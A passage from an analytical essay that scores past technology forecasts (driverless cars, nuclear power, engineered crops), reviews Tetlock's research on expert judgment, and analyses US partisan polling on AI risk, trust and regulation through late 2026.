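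Transit did decline, as O'Toole expected. O'Toole (2020), in *Transit*, showed that ridership fell in 40 of the 50 largest urban areas in 2018 and in 44 of them over five years. The pandemic then emptied buses and trains, and in 2022 he told a Senate committee that it had sped up a trend already under way (O'Toole (2022), *Testimony of Randal O'Toole*). In 2024 Americans still took about a fifth fewer transit trips than in 2019. But most of the decline came before driverless taxis, the dramatic part of his forecast, were common anywhere, so it had other causes. He has not changed his conclusion, and O'Toole (2025), in *$2 Trillion and No One Aboard*, was still attacking transit subsidies.

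One of the forecasts that suited O'Toole's libertarian politics has held up well. In 2016 the Obama administration wanted to spend billions of dollars on pilot projects for "smart roads", with electronic equipment to guide driverless cars. O'Toole called this foolish because the cars would navigate with their own maps and sensors. Waymo's taxis do this, so he was right that the government programme was unnecessary.

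Transit advocates had their own commitments, but their best argument did not depend on when driverless cars would arrive. Walker argued that dense cities are short of space, and that no technology changes the space a car takes up. Streetsblog USA's *No, Driverless Cars Won’t Make Transit Obsolete* quoted a Seattle transit blog's calculation. If driverless cars double the number of vehicles a road can carry, and each holds an average of 1.5 people, transit still carries more people wherever it can move more than three in the space one ordinary car needs. Badger's figures support the same conclusion for the busiest routes. A highway lane carries about 2,000 cars an hour, and driverless cars might quadruple that to 8,000. At 1.5 people per car, that is 12,000 people, while the best rail systems can carry more than 50,000.

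Walker conceded that driverless taxis could replace buses in low-density areas, where he said many buses ran for fairness rather than ridership. His disagreement with O'Toole was therefore narrower than their rhetoric suggested. Both expected transit to survive in Manhattan and thought it vulnerable in outer suburbs. They disagreed about the cities in between, where driverless cars are not yet common enough to show who was right. Walker later advised transit supporters to read O'Toole, saying in Human Transit's *How to Read the Best Anti-Transit Writing* that O'Toole's biases were obvious but that he knew the subject.

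Other replies relied on trends that soon reversed. *Why driverless vehicles won't be the death of public transportation* (Adler, 2016), published by the environmental magazine *Grist*, argued that Americans were driving less and that transit carried more riders each year. National transit ridership fell by 4.4% between 2014 and 2016. Adler's main forecast, that transit would survive, has been right so far, but he supported it with a mistaken claim that suited his side.

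The more cautious officials made fairly accurate forecasts. In 2018 Tina Quigley, who ran the transport commission in Las Vegas, told Badger that she did not expect the visions of driverless cars to come true within five years, and that some might not within ten. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened a small driverless taxi service there in 2025. Quigley's caution also suited her employer, which was planning a light rail line.

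Political opposition to driverless cars came from both the left and the right. Baron's *Autonomous Vehicles Confront a Political Viability Crisis*, a 2018 review of about 225 sources, found conservative writers who feared that governments would use the cars to ration travel or would ban human drivers. One columnist called the cars "emasculating, imprisoning, anti-American, and inhuman". Writers on the left feared corporate power, lost jobs and more traffic. Baron is a public affairs firm, and such firms earn money by advising companies on political threats, so it had reason to overstate the danger.

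Few people who had these fears said when they expected them to come true. No American state has banned human drivers, but this does not disprove a forecast that a ban would come after most cars had become driverless. Baron's own forecast of a political crisis is easier to judge. Cities and unions have fought driverless taxis, but the taxis now operate in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states.

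The safety evidence favours the optimists about Waymo, though not about every company. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. They found about 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. Deaths alone are too rare to compare over that distance, because about 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, which implies fewer than one death over the same mileage.

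After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the left-wing magazine *Mother Jones* wrote that Uber was the kind of company that would cut corners. Federal investigators later criticized Uber's safety culture, and Uber sold its driverless car division in 2020. The same distrust of big companies was a poor guide to Waymo.

### Nuclear growth and energy demand

Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) describes a 1962 forecast that the Commission designed to sell reactors. The forecast combined steady growth in electricity demand with optimistic estimates of reactor costs. Politicians of both parties supported nuclear power at the time, so the Commission's commitment was to a technology rather than to a party.

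The early forecasts were reasonable. According to an article in the magazine Resources, a 1962 estimate put nuclear capacity in 1980 at 40 gigawatts, and projections published in 1964 put it at 60 to 90. The country reached about 52. The forecasts for 2000 were much worse. In 1972 the Commission expected between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by then. *Nuclear Power Development* (2004) gives actual capacity in November 2003 as 98.2 gigawatts, from 104 reactors. The Commission's range was about 8 to 15 times too high.

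Amory Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, was on the other side. *Energy Strategy* (Lovins 1976) contrasted two possible futures. The "hard path" was official policy, which he took to mean 450 to 800 reactors by 2000, along with hundreds of large coal-fired power stations. The "soft path" combined more efficient energy use with small-scale renewable sources. He wanted the United States to phase out nuclear power altogether.

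Lovins wrote that nuclear power would be unattractive even if it were clean, safe, economic and assured of fuel, because a society that relied on it would need centralized control by a technical elite. Rothman and Lichter suspected nuclear power's critics of having similar political motives, but Lovins stated his openly, alongside technical objections.

Lovins's forecast of total energy use was nevertheless one of the most accurate of the decade. He sketched a demand of about 95 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) for 2000, when most official projections were between 130 and 170. Craig and colleagues put actual use at about 98 quads (103 exajoules). They also reviewed other well-known forecasts, including Walter Dupree and James West's, the government's last official one before the 1973 Arab oil embargo, a major 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, and a 1979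 forecast that the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson produced from a statistical model. Lovins cited lower estimates from the Institute for Energy Analysis, whose director, Alvin Weinberg, was a leading supporter of nuclear power.

| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Year | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
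| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Weinberg's institute | 1976 | 107–133 | +3% to +29% |
| Lovins | 1976 | 100 | −3% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

Weinberg and Lovins disagreed about reactors, but the lower end of Weinberg's range, which his institute thought more probable, was as close to the truth as Lovins's figure. Both had looked for reasons why demand might grow more slowly, such as population changes and waste that people could cheaply avoid. Most other forecasters extended past trends. American energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades until the 1973 oil embargo broke that pattern. Craig and colleagues attribute most of the errors to surprises like this, which the models left out, and say that forecasters were far too confident. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed roughly the right energy prices for 2000, but their model poorly represented how technology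 would respond to them.

Lovins was much less accurate about where the energy would come from. He thought small renewable sources could meet virtually all American needs by 2025, but fossil fuels were still supplying about four-fifths of them in the mid-2020s. He also expected total use to fall after 2000, though Craig and colleagues point out that it had been growing by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. He did describe his figures as illustrative and as the result of a choice, which the country did not make. But that makes his accuracy on total use less impressive, since the total came out near his figure without the policies that were supposed to produce it. He also wrote that renewable energy and conservation might be popular with everyone, "like motherhood", but wind power now divides Republicans and Democrats far more than nuclear power does.

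A better test is to score a whole group's forecasts, and the ones for 2000 that Cohen and Lichter collected in 1980 allow a rough version. Energy use grew by about a quarter, and each side's forecasts were wrong in the direction that suited its position. Half of the dozen activist leaders had expected no growth, about 25 points too low, while most people in every other group had expected growth of at least 50%, which was at least about 25 points too high.

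Experts also judged the forecasts according to their own politics before anyone knew how the forecasts would turn out. Craig and colleagues describe a survey of nearly 200 prominent energy experts that Martin Greenberger and others ran around 1980. Greenberger's team used attitude questions to sort the experts into "traditionalists", who favoured growth and nuclear power, and "reformists", who favoured conservation and renewable energy. Each expert then graded well-known energy studies from A to E.

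| Study | Quality: traditionalists | Quality: reformists |
|---|---|---|
| Lovins's soft path | E | A− |
| Ford Foundation Energy Policy Project | D | A− |
| Stobaugh and Yergin | D | A |
| Government report on Project Independence | C | E |
| Ford Foundation and Resources for the Future | A | A |

*Soft vs hard energy paths* soon collected ten essays by critics of Lovins. The traditionalists gave an E to a study whose total for 2000 turned out almost exactly right, but the grade may still have been fair, because graders were assessing the analysis, and a weak analysis can produce a correct number. The 1963 study by Resources for the Future was nearly right about 1980 only because its growth rate was too low before the embargo and too high afterwards. The graders may also have had different priors, as in the earlier example of the reactor study.

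Politicians also used forecasts as slogans. In 1973 Richard Nixon announced Project Independence, which was supposed to end oil imports by 1980. Craig and colleagues write that the graph behind it had little or no analytical basis, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973. Paul Craig worked for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, which may have influenced which failures he and his two coauthors chose to describe, but the energy totals come from public statistics. In an account from Berkeley Lab, Jonathan Koomey says that every forecast contains hidden assumptions and value judgments, and that the best forecasters make them explicit. Lovins did this better than the Atomic Energy Commission.

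### Genetic engineering

Scientists were the first to warn about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers to postpone some experiments. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines in 1976. The dispute then became political. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work in the city for several months, and the left-wing group Science for the People campaigned for limits.

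No known epidemic has come from this research in fifty years. The government relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s, and patients have used insulin from engineered bacteria since 1982. Anyone who thought a disaster likely was wrong, but the record is weaker evidence against people who only thought it possible. If the chance of an epidemic were 6% a year, fifty years would pass without one about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk that large but almost none against a risk of one in a thousand a year. The precautions may also have prevented accidents.

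Warnings about engineered crops were often much more confident. In 2008 the future King Charles III, who had long promoted organic farming, predicted that such crops would cause the worst environmental disaster in history. Others predicted widespread illness. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than others. It compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten the crops since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people ate very little of them. It found no sign of harm in rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, coeliac disease or food allergies. Such comparisons would miss a small effect, but they would show widespread illness of the kind some campaigners had forecast.

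The committee found no conclusive evidence that engineered crops had directly caused environmental problems, but it called the spread of weeds resistant to the herbicide glyphosate a major agricultural problem. Farmers had sprayed glyphosate heavily because engineered crops could survive it. Critics had warned about resistance from the start, while some of the industry's scientists had thought it unlikely.

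Evidence since 2016 gives the critics some further support. Tabashnik and colleagues (2023) counted 26 cases in which crops engineered to kill insects had become less effective in the field because the insects evolved resistance. Reynier and Rubin (2025) compared American counties before and after farmers adopted engineered seeds, and concluded that the extra glyphosate farmers used had lowered birth weights in rural areas. If they are right, the harm came from how farmers grew the crops, whereas most people had feared eating them.

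Promoters also overstated their case. In the late 1990s the seed company Monsanto ran advertisements in Europe presenting biotechnology as an answer to future hunger. In 2000 *Time* magazine's cover suggested that Golden Rice, engineered to supply vitamin A, could save a million children a year. The Philippines did not approve it for farmers to grow until 2021, and a court withdrew the approval in 2024. Supporters blame the delay on campaigners and regulators, while critics blame the rice's poor yields in some early field trials. If the supporters are right, the forecast failed partly because opponents worked to block the rice.

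The effect of engineered crops on harvests depends on the country. The National Academies found no evidence in government data that the crops had sped up the growth of American yields. Klümper and Qaim (2014), who combined 147 studies from around the world, found that the crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide quantities by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. Farmers who could not afford good pest control before had the most to gain. Even a 22% increase in yields falls far short of ending hunger, which also depends on poverty and war.

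The commitments behind these errors were to organic farming, a company's products or a research programme, and they do not divide neatly into left and right. Charles was not a socialist, and American liberals and conservatives have differed little over engineered food.

### Scoring thousands of forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of hand-picked cases by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. From the 1980s he asked people who advised or commented on politics and economics to give probabilities for future events, such as whether a government would fall. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results. The experts made some 28,000 predictions, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, and on average did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that predicted things would continue as they were.

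Tetlock measured two qualities. A forecaster has good calibration if events to which they give a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Good discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. Suppose that five of ten possible events take place. A forecaster who gives every one of them 50% is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate at all. A standard way to combine the two qualities is to average the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

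score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. One who gives 90% to the five that happen and 10% to the others scores 0.01. One who gives all ten 80% scores 0.34, which is worse than always guessing 50%. Tetlock found a similar pattern in his early work, where experts who were 80% confident were right only about half the time.

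Whether experts were on the left or the right predicted little about their accuracy. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, LeCompte reports that moderates beat extremists on every scale Tetlock used, including left to right and optimist to pessimist. The best predictor was how experts thought. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs," who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes," who combine many small ideas and look for flaws in their own arguments. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination.

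Tetlock's finding that left-wing and right-wing experts were equally accurate counts against the idea that one side of politics forecasts better than the other. Both groups could still be politically biased, because they could err equally far in opposite directions.

Tetlock's scale from optimist to pessimist is the part of his study closest to disputes about technology. "Boomsters" trust that markets and human ingenuity will overcome shortages, and "doomsters" expect growth to run into limits and cause collapse. Neither group forecast clearly better, but extreme members of both pulled down the hedgehogs' average because they expected too much change, for better or for worse. O'Toole's forecast of extinct transit systems, the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor forecasts and the predicted crop disaster also overestimated change.

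Lovins does not fit on the scale from boomster to doomster, because he was optimistic about solar heating and pessimistic about reactors. Supporting one technology and opposing its rival is better evidence of political commitment than general optimism is, though a forecaster might also do this because they think the technology they support costs less.

Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be overrepresented among people who made the most spectacularly far-sighted predictions, although they were less accurate on average. A hedgehog who often makes extreme forecasts will sometimes be the only person who is right. Lovins's figure of 95 quads might have been right for this reason or because his analysis was better, and one correct number is not enough to tell which.

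Tetlock also tested whether experts changed their minds as much as they should. Before an event, he asked them how likely it would be if their own view were correct and how likely if a rival view were. He took the likelihood ratio from their answers rather than estimating it himself, and used Bayes' theorem to calculate how far their beliefs should move. When events favored the rival view, hedgehogs moved 19% as far as they should have and foxes 59%. When events favored their own view, hedgehogs moved 80% as far and foxes 60%.

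The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed. The optimist about driverless cars in the earlier example sees a safe year, then a string of crashes that is equally strong evidence against the cars' safety.

| | Before | After the safe year | After the crashes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Fox | 80% | 87% | 77% |
| Hedgehog | 80% | 90% | 87% |

A hedgehog who began as an optimist becomes more confident after evidence that should have cancelled out, and one who began as a pessimist would become more pessimistic.

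Experts who had been wrong usually had an explanation, and Tetlock sorted these into seven kinds. Experts said that the test had been unfair, that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it would still happen later. Some called the future hopelessly unpredictable or blamed bad luck. Others said they had made the right mistake, because erring in the opposite direction would have been more dangerous. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, recalls that when Mikhail Gorbachev changed the Soviet Union, liberals who had been sure that Reagan was dangerous and conservatives who had been sure that the Soviet system was permanent all explained their errors away.

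Some of these excuses are true. Energy forecasters had no way to include the oil embargo in their models, and Golden Rice's supporters could fairly point to obstruction. Tetlock therefore tried giving experts credit for near misses and difficult questions, but only implausibly generous credit closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Experts also applied a double standard, rejecting the same excuses from their rivals.

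The easiest excuse for a technology forecast that hasn't come true is that it will still happen later. O'Toole made that excuse harder to use by naming 2030. His "zombie agencies" are too vague to score, but his prediction that transit would be extinct outside a few very dense areas can be scored. Three years before 2030, transit systems were still running in nearly every large American city.

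## Party politics and public opinion on AI risk

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough to show whether their fears about it follow party lines, and how that has changed. Nobody can score a forecast that AI will destroy humanity the way Tetlock scored his experts' predictions.

In 2023 Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did. By late 2026 Democrats worried more, liberals were more likely than conservatives to fear that AI would end humanity, and Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that the government could regulate it. Both parties wanted people to keep AI under control, but they disagreed about how serious the danger was and how much it mattered to stay ahead of China.

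### How worried people are

Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, based on a survey of 5,023 adults (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

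The Democrats' figure had been 31% in 2021. Fifteen points of the 20-point rise came by 2023, when Joe Biden was president, so distrust of Donald Trump's government cannot explain most of it. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may explain more.

Gallup (2026) found that 40% of adults in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 thought AI did more harm than good. The overall share was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, even though Republicans were no longer the more worried party.

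The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken a few days earlier. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) covers a July survey on how risky AI was for society. Two other polls from 2026 covered jobs. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens in February and March, as ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes, and Axios reported a Harris poll in May.

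| Source | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | AI is developing too fast | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| YouGov | The risks of AI are very serious | 29% | 53% | 24 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 84% | 85% | 1 |
| ScienceBlog | Workers worried about losing their job or hours to AI | 32% | 50% | 18 |
| Axios | AI will harm their own career and wages | 32% | 40% | 8 |

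The Wisconsin researchers called AI a relatively nonpartisan issue, while YouGov found a partisan gap as wide as many of those on nuclear power. Both findings can be right. Suppose 53% of Democrats think the risks are very serious and another 32% think they are milder, while the figures for Republicans are 29% and 55%. The gap is 24 points if a pollster counts only the first answer, but 1 point if the pollster counts both. Democrats and Republicans would then be about equally likely to think AI is risky, but Democrats would be more likely to think the risks are very serious.

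The size of the gap also depends on which danger a pollster asks about. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no detectable effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a report by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, describes a 2025 poll in which Democrats worried more than Republicans about the environmental effects of every industry covered. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

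Age probably explains some of the party gap. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Young voters lean towards the Democrats, and Axios notes that many of them fear AI will take the entry-level jobs they hope to get. A young Democrat's worry about AI may therefore be about work rather than politics. Comparing Republicans and Democrats of the same age could test this, but the published figures do not allow it.

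### Whether AI could destroy humanity

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures in September 2026 were 61% and 44%. Liberals went from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them, and almost all of the change was among liberals.

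This is some of the best evidence that politics affects opinion on advanced AI risk, because liberals and conservatives started with nearly the same views. If both groups had seen the same news about AI and weighed it in the same way, their views should have stayed close. But they may have followed different news. Liberals may also have expected more harm because they doubted that the Trump administration would restrain AI companies. And some people may have changed their politics instead of their view of AI.

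In a September Politico poll quoted in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of that month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

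Unlike Tetlock's forecasts, these figures don't measure the probabilities people assign. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both call it a real possibility, and they might be equally concerned. Even if Republicans and Democrats gave very different probabilities, questions like these might not reveal the difference at all.

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans, were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Part of the party gap on AI may therefore come from a more general difference in how Democrats and Republicans think about catastrophe.

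### Whom people trust

After the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less trust in the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares surveys from 2024 and February 2026. The table gives the share of each party with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI.

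| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans went from being 16 points more doubtful of the government than Democrats to being 13 points less doubtful, a swing of 29 points. The explanation based on trust predicts a swing like this, which also shows that much of this distrust is of particular people and not of regulation in general. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

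The partisan gap in trust also grew for technology companies, although elections don't change who runs them. In a Harris poll reported by Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap widened for Nvidia, Meta and X too. John Gerzema, who runs the polling company, said that Americans had seen big technology companies as progressive for a decade and that AI firms had now shifted to the right, with one exception.

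Anthropic was the exception, with a score that differed by only 1 point between the parties. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If voters simply copied their leaders, Republicans should have turned against the company, and Axios's figures show no sign that they did so more than Democrats. But the quarrel may have cancelled out a shift towards Republicans that Anthropic would otherwise have shared with its competitors.

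Voters do not yet clearly associate AI with one party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from the same week, gave the Democrats a lead of 42% to 29%. The polls probably disagree because Quinnipiac asked which party would do better and recorded "no difference" only if voters volunteered it, while AP-NORC counted people who trusted neither party. Quinnipiac also interviewed only registered voters.

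People's ratings of Trump on AI may reveal little about their views on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how he was handling it, close to the 34% of voters in Quinnipiac's poll who approved of his overall performance. Many people who knew nothing of his AI policy could have answered from their general opinion of him. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled several issues better than Trump. Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 65 points on AI regulation and 75 on immigration. Even so, 24% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% on immigration.

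### What people want done

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and similar shares of Republicans and Democrats agreed. Republicans and Democrats also placed similar importance on protecting workers and promoting innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

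Support for safety rules was almost as broad. In the Quinnipiac poll on AI, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Republicans are roughly 30% of American adults, so even if the other 14% were all Republicans, slightly more than half of Republicans supported the rule. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll which also found that most voters wanted new regulations.

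Agreement on the direction of policy can hide disagreement about how much to do. ScienceBlog says Americans of both parties believe "in roughly equal measure" that the government has done too little to restrain AI. But in the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held this belief. That 24-point gap is wider than the partisan gap on nuclear power in four of the five polls from 2025 and 2026.

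Support for a policy also depends on its stated drawbacks. Quinnipiac found overwhelming support with a question that mentioned slower development. When Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, the public was split, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize the lead. According to Goddard's headline, fears of China caused the polarization. This is plausible because Pew had already found in June that Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to consider American leadership in AI important. If the explanation is right, the parties could disagree about a pause even if they feared AI equally.

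### Conservatives' earlier wariness

A few years ago, conservatives were warier of AI than liberals, as they were of self-driving cars. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports five online studies that support this. In the first, 400 people read a short text about AI, including a warning that it could take jobs and might one day become more intelligent than humans and hurt them. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it was to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be relying on it. People with more conservative social views saw more risk in using AI to diagnose diseases and drive cars, and were less comfortable with both.

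On its own, social conservatism accounted for only 1% of the variation in comfort with AI diagnosis and 4% of the variation in comfort with driverless cars. It had no detectable effect on how risky people thought AI was in general. Women rated their comfort about 10 points lower than men did.

Castelo and Ward suspected that politics would matter only where mistakes have serious consequences. In their second study, 221 people rated how consequential each of 27 tasks was, from flying a plane to evaluating jokes, and 417 others said how much they would trust AI to do them. More conservative people trusted AI less on the 21 more consequential tasks, but only by 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of conservatism, which would be hard to notice in everyday life. They trusted it no less on the other six. The third study, of 502 people, found a larger difference. Conservatives saw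 more risk than liberals in AI driving a car but not in AI recommending music.

The last two studies tried to win conservatives over by appealing to their values. The fourth had 400 participants. Some read that AI in healthcare would reduce the number of infected and diseased people, an appeal to purity, and others read that it would make care fairer. Conservatives supported AI about equally after either argument, while liberals liked it less after the purity argument. The fifth study recruited 200 conservatives and added appeals to tradition and patriotism, and again the argument made no difference. Castelo and Ward reported both failures in full, which makes the rest of their work easier to trust. They suggest that the arguments might have worked better coming from trusted conservatives than from university researchers.

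Castelo and Ward attribute conservatives' aversion to AI to a psychological trait, greater sensitivity to threat. If that were right, conservatives should have become the most frightened group as AI grew more powerful, but liberals did. Castelo and Ward also mention another possibility, that conservatives disliked the companies making AI, which in 2021 included Google and Facebook, firms many conservatives considered hostile. That explanation fits later events much better, because Republicans warmed to AI companies as the companies moved closer to Trump. The comparison is imperfect, since trusting a machine with a diagnosis is different from expecting machines to end humanity.

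Values can influence opinion about AI without corresponding closely to party. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in spring 2021. Individualism and egalitarianism, two values from cultural cognition theory, were important in explaining people's attitudes to AI, as were general caution about risk and distrust of new technology. People who expected to benefit from AI were more likely to support its use, but that expectation was only weakly related to their views on governing it. The researchers' statistical model assumed that values shape attitudes to AI, not the reverse. That assumption was reasonable when few people thought much about AI, but it may become less reasonable as AI becomes an election issue.

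### Competing political narratives

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond when a politician takes a position on AI. It included 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, surveyed in October and early November 2024. Some, chosen at random, read a statement by a fictional politician, and the rest read nothing. An optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for AI, a pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced one combined the two. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

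Few people knew much about AI. Only 24% of those who read no statement knew that AI systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, even though the researchers offered money for correct answers. But 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
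|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No detectable change |

The petitions were real ones on Change.org, and people could choose an optimistic, balanced or pessimistic text. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people less willing to sign any petition, and those still willing leaned more towards the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that putting AI into politics reduces polarization, meaning differences in belief, not dislike of opponents. They suggest that parties avoid the issue because it doesn't divide voters or bring out supporters.

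The experiment does show that people listened to the other side. The optimistic statement mostly moved pessimists, and the pessimistic one mostly moved optimists. Neither political ideology nor country made a detectable difference to these effects. But unbiased people would also respond mostly to the opposing statement, since pessimists had probably already heard the pessimistic argument and optimists the optimistic one.

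The conclusion about politics in general is weaker. The politician in the statements was fictional, so voters could not tell whether the speaker was on their side, which an elite cue depends on. Outside the experiment, most voters hear politicians they have chosen to listen to, and hear them repeatedly. The statements were also about jobs, not AI escaping human control. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

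Battiston and colleagues found that AI hardly featured in party platforms in 2024, but Ortutay and Sanders report that by October 2026 the data centres that run AI were prominent in major midterm races.

### Trump's remarks in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. These remarks allow a natural test of elite cues. If Republicans follow Trump, their worry about AI should have fallen after the first remark and risen somewhat after the second. A rise would be especially good evidence that they follow him, since neither age nor distrust of companies would explain a reversal at that time.

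The available polls do not establish whether the "hoax" remark widened the partisan divide. YouGov and AP-NORC both interviewed people in the two weeks after the remark and found partisan gaps of 24 and 22 points, but neither published a party breakdown of the same question from just before it. The nearest substitute is the Annenberg survey, which six months earlier had found a 24-point gap on whether the government had done too little about AI. That comparison gives no sign that the remark widened the divide, though the questions differ enough that it could have missed a moderate change. The gap was 1 point in the Wisconsin poll in July and 24 points in YouGov's in September, but the difference in wording could account for the whole increase.

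That month, Republicans were also hearing leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI call for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump resisted one because of China. Quinnipiac polled people on AI after warnings about rogue AI agents. If Trump's remark reassured some Republicans while the warnings alarmed others, their average answer might hardly have changed.

The November remark is even harder to assess, because Politico, CBS News, YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos had all published their polls by 8 October. Trump's message was also unclear enough that Republicans who wanted to follow him could have cited him on either side. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

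A version of the three-country experiment could separate Trump's influence from that of other news. Researchers would show some Republicans his September remark, some his November remark and some neither, with both remarks attributed to him. They would then ask all of them how likely they think AI is to destroy humanity.

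## Why AI experts disagree about AI risk

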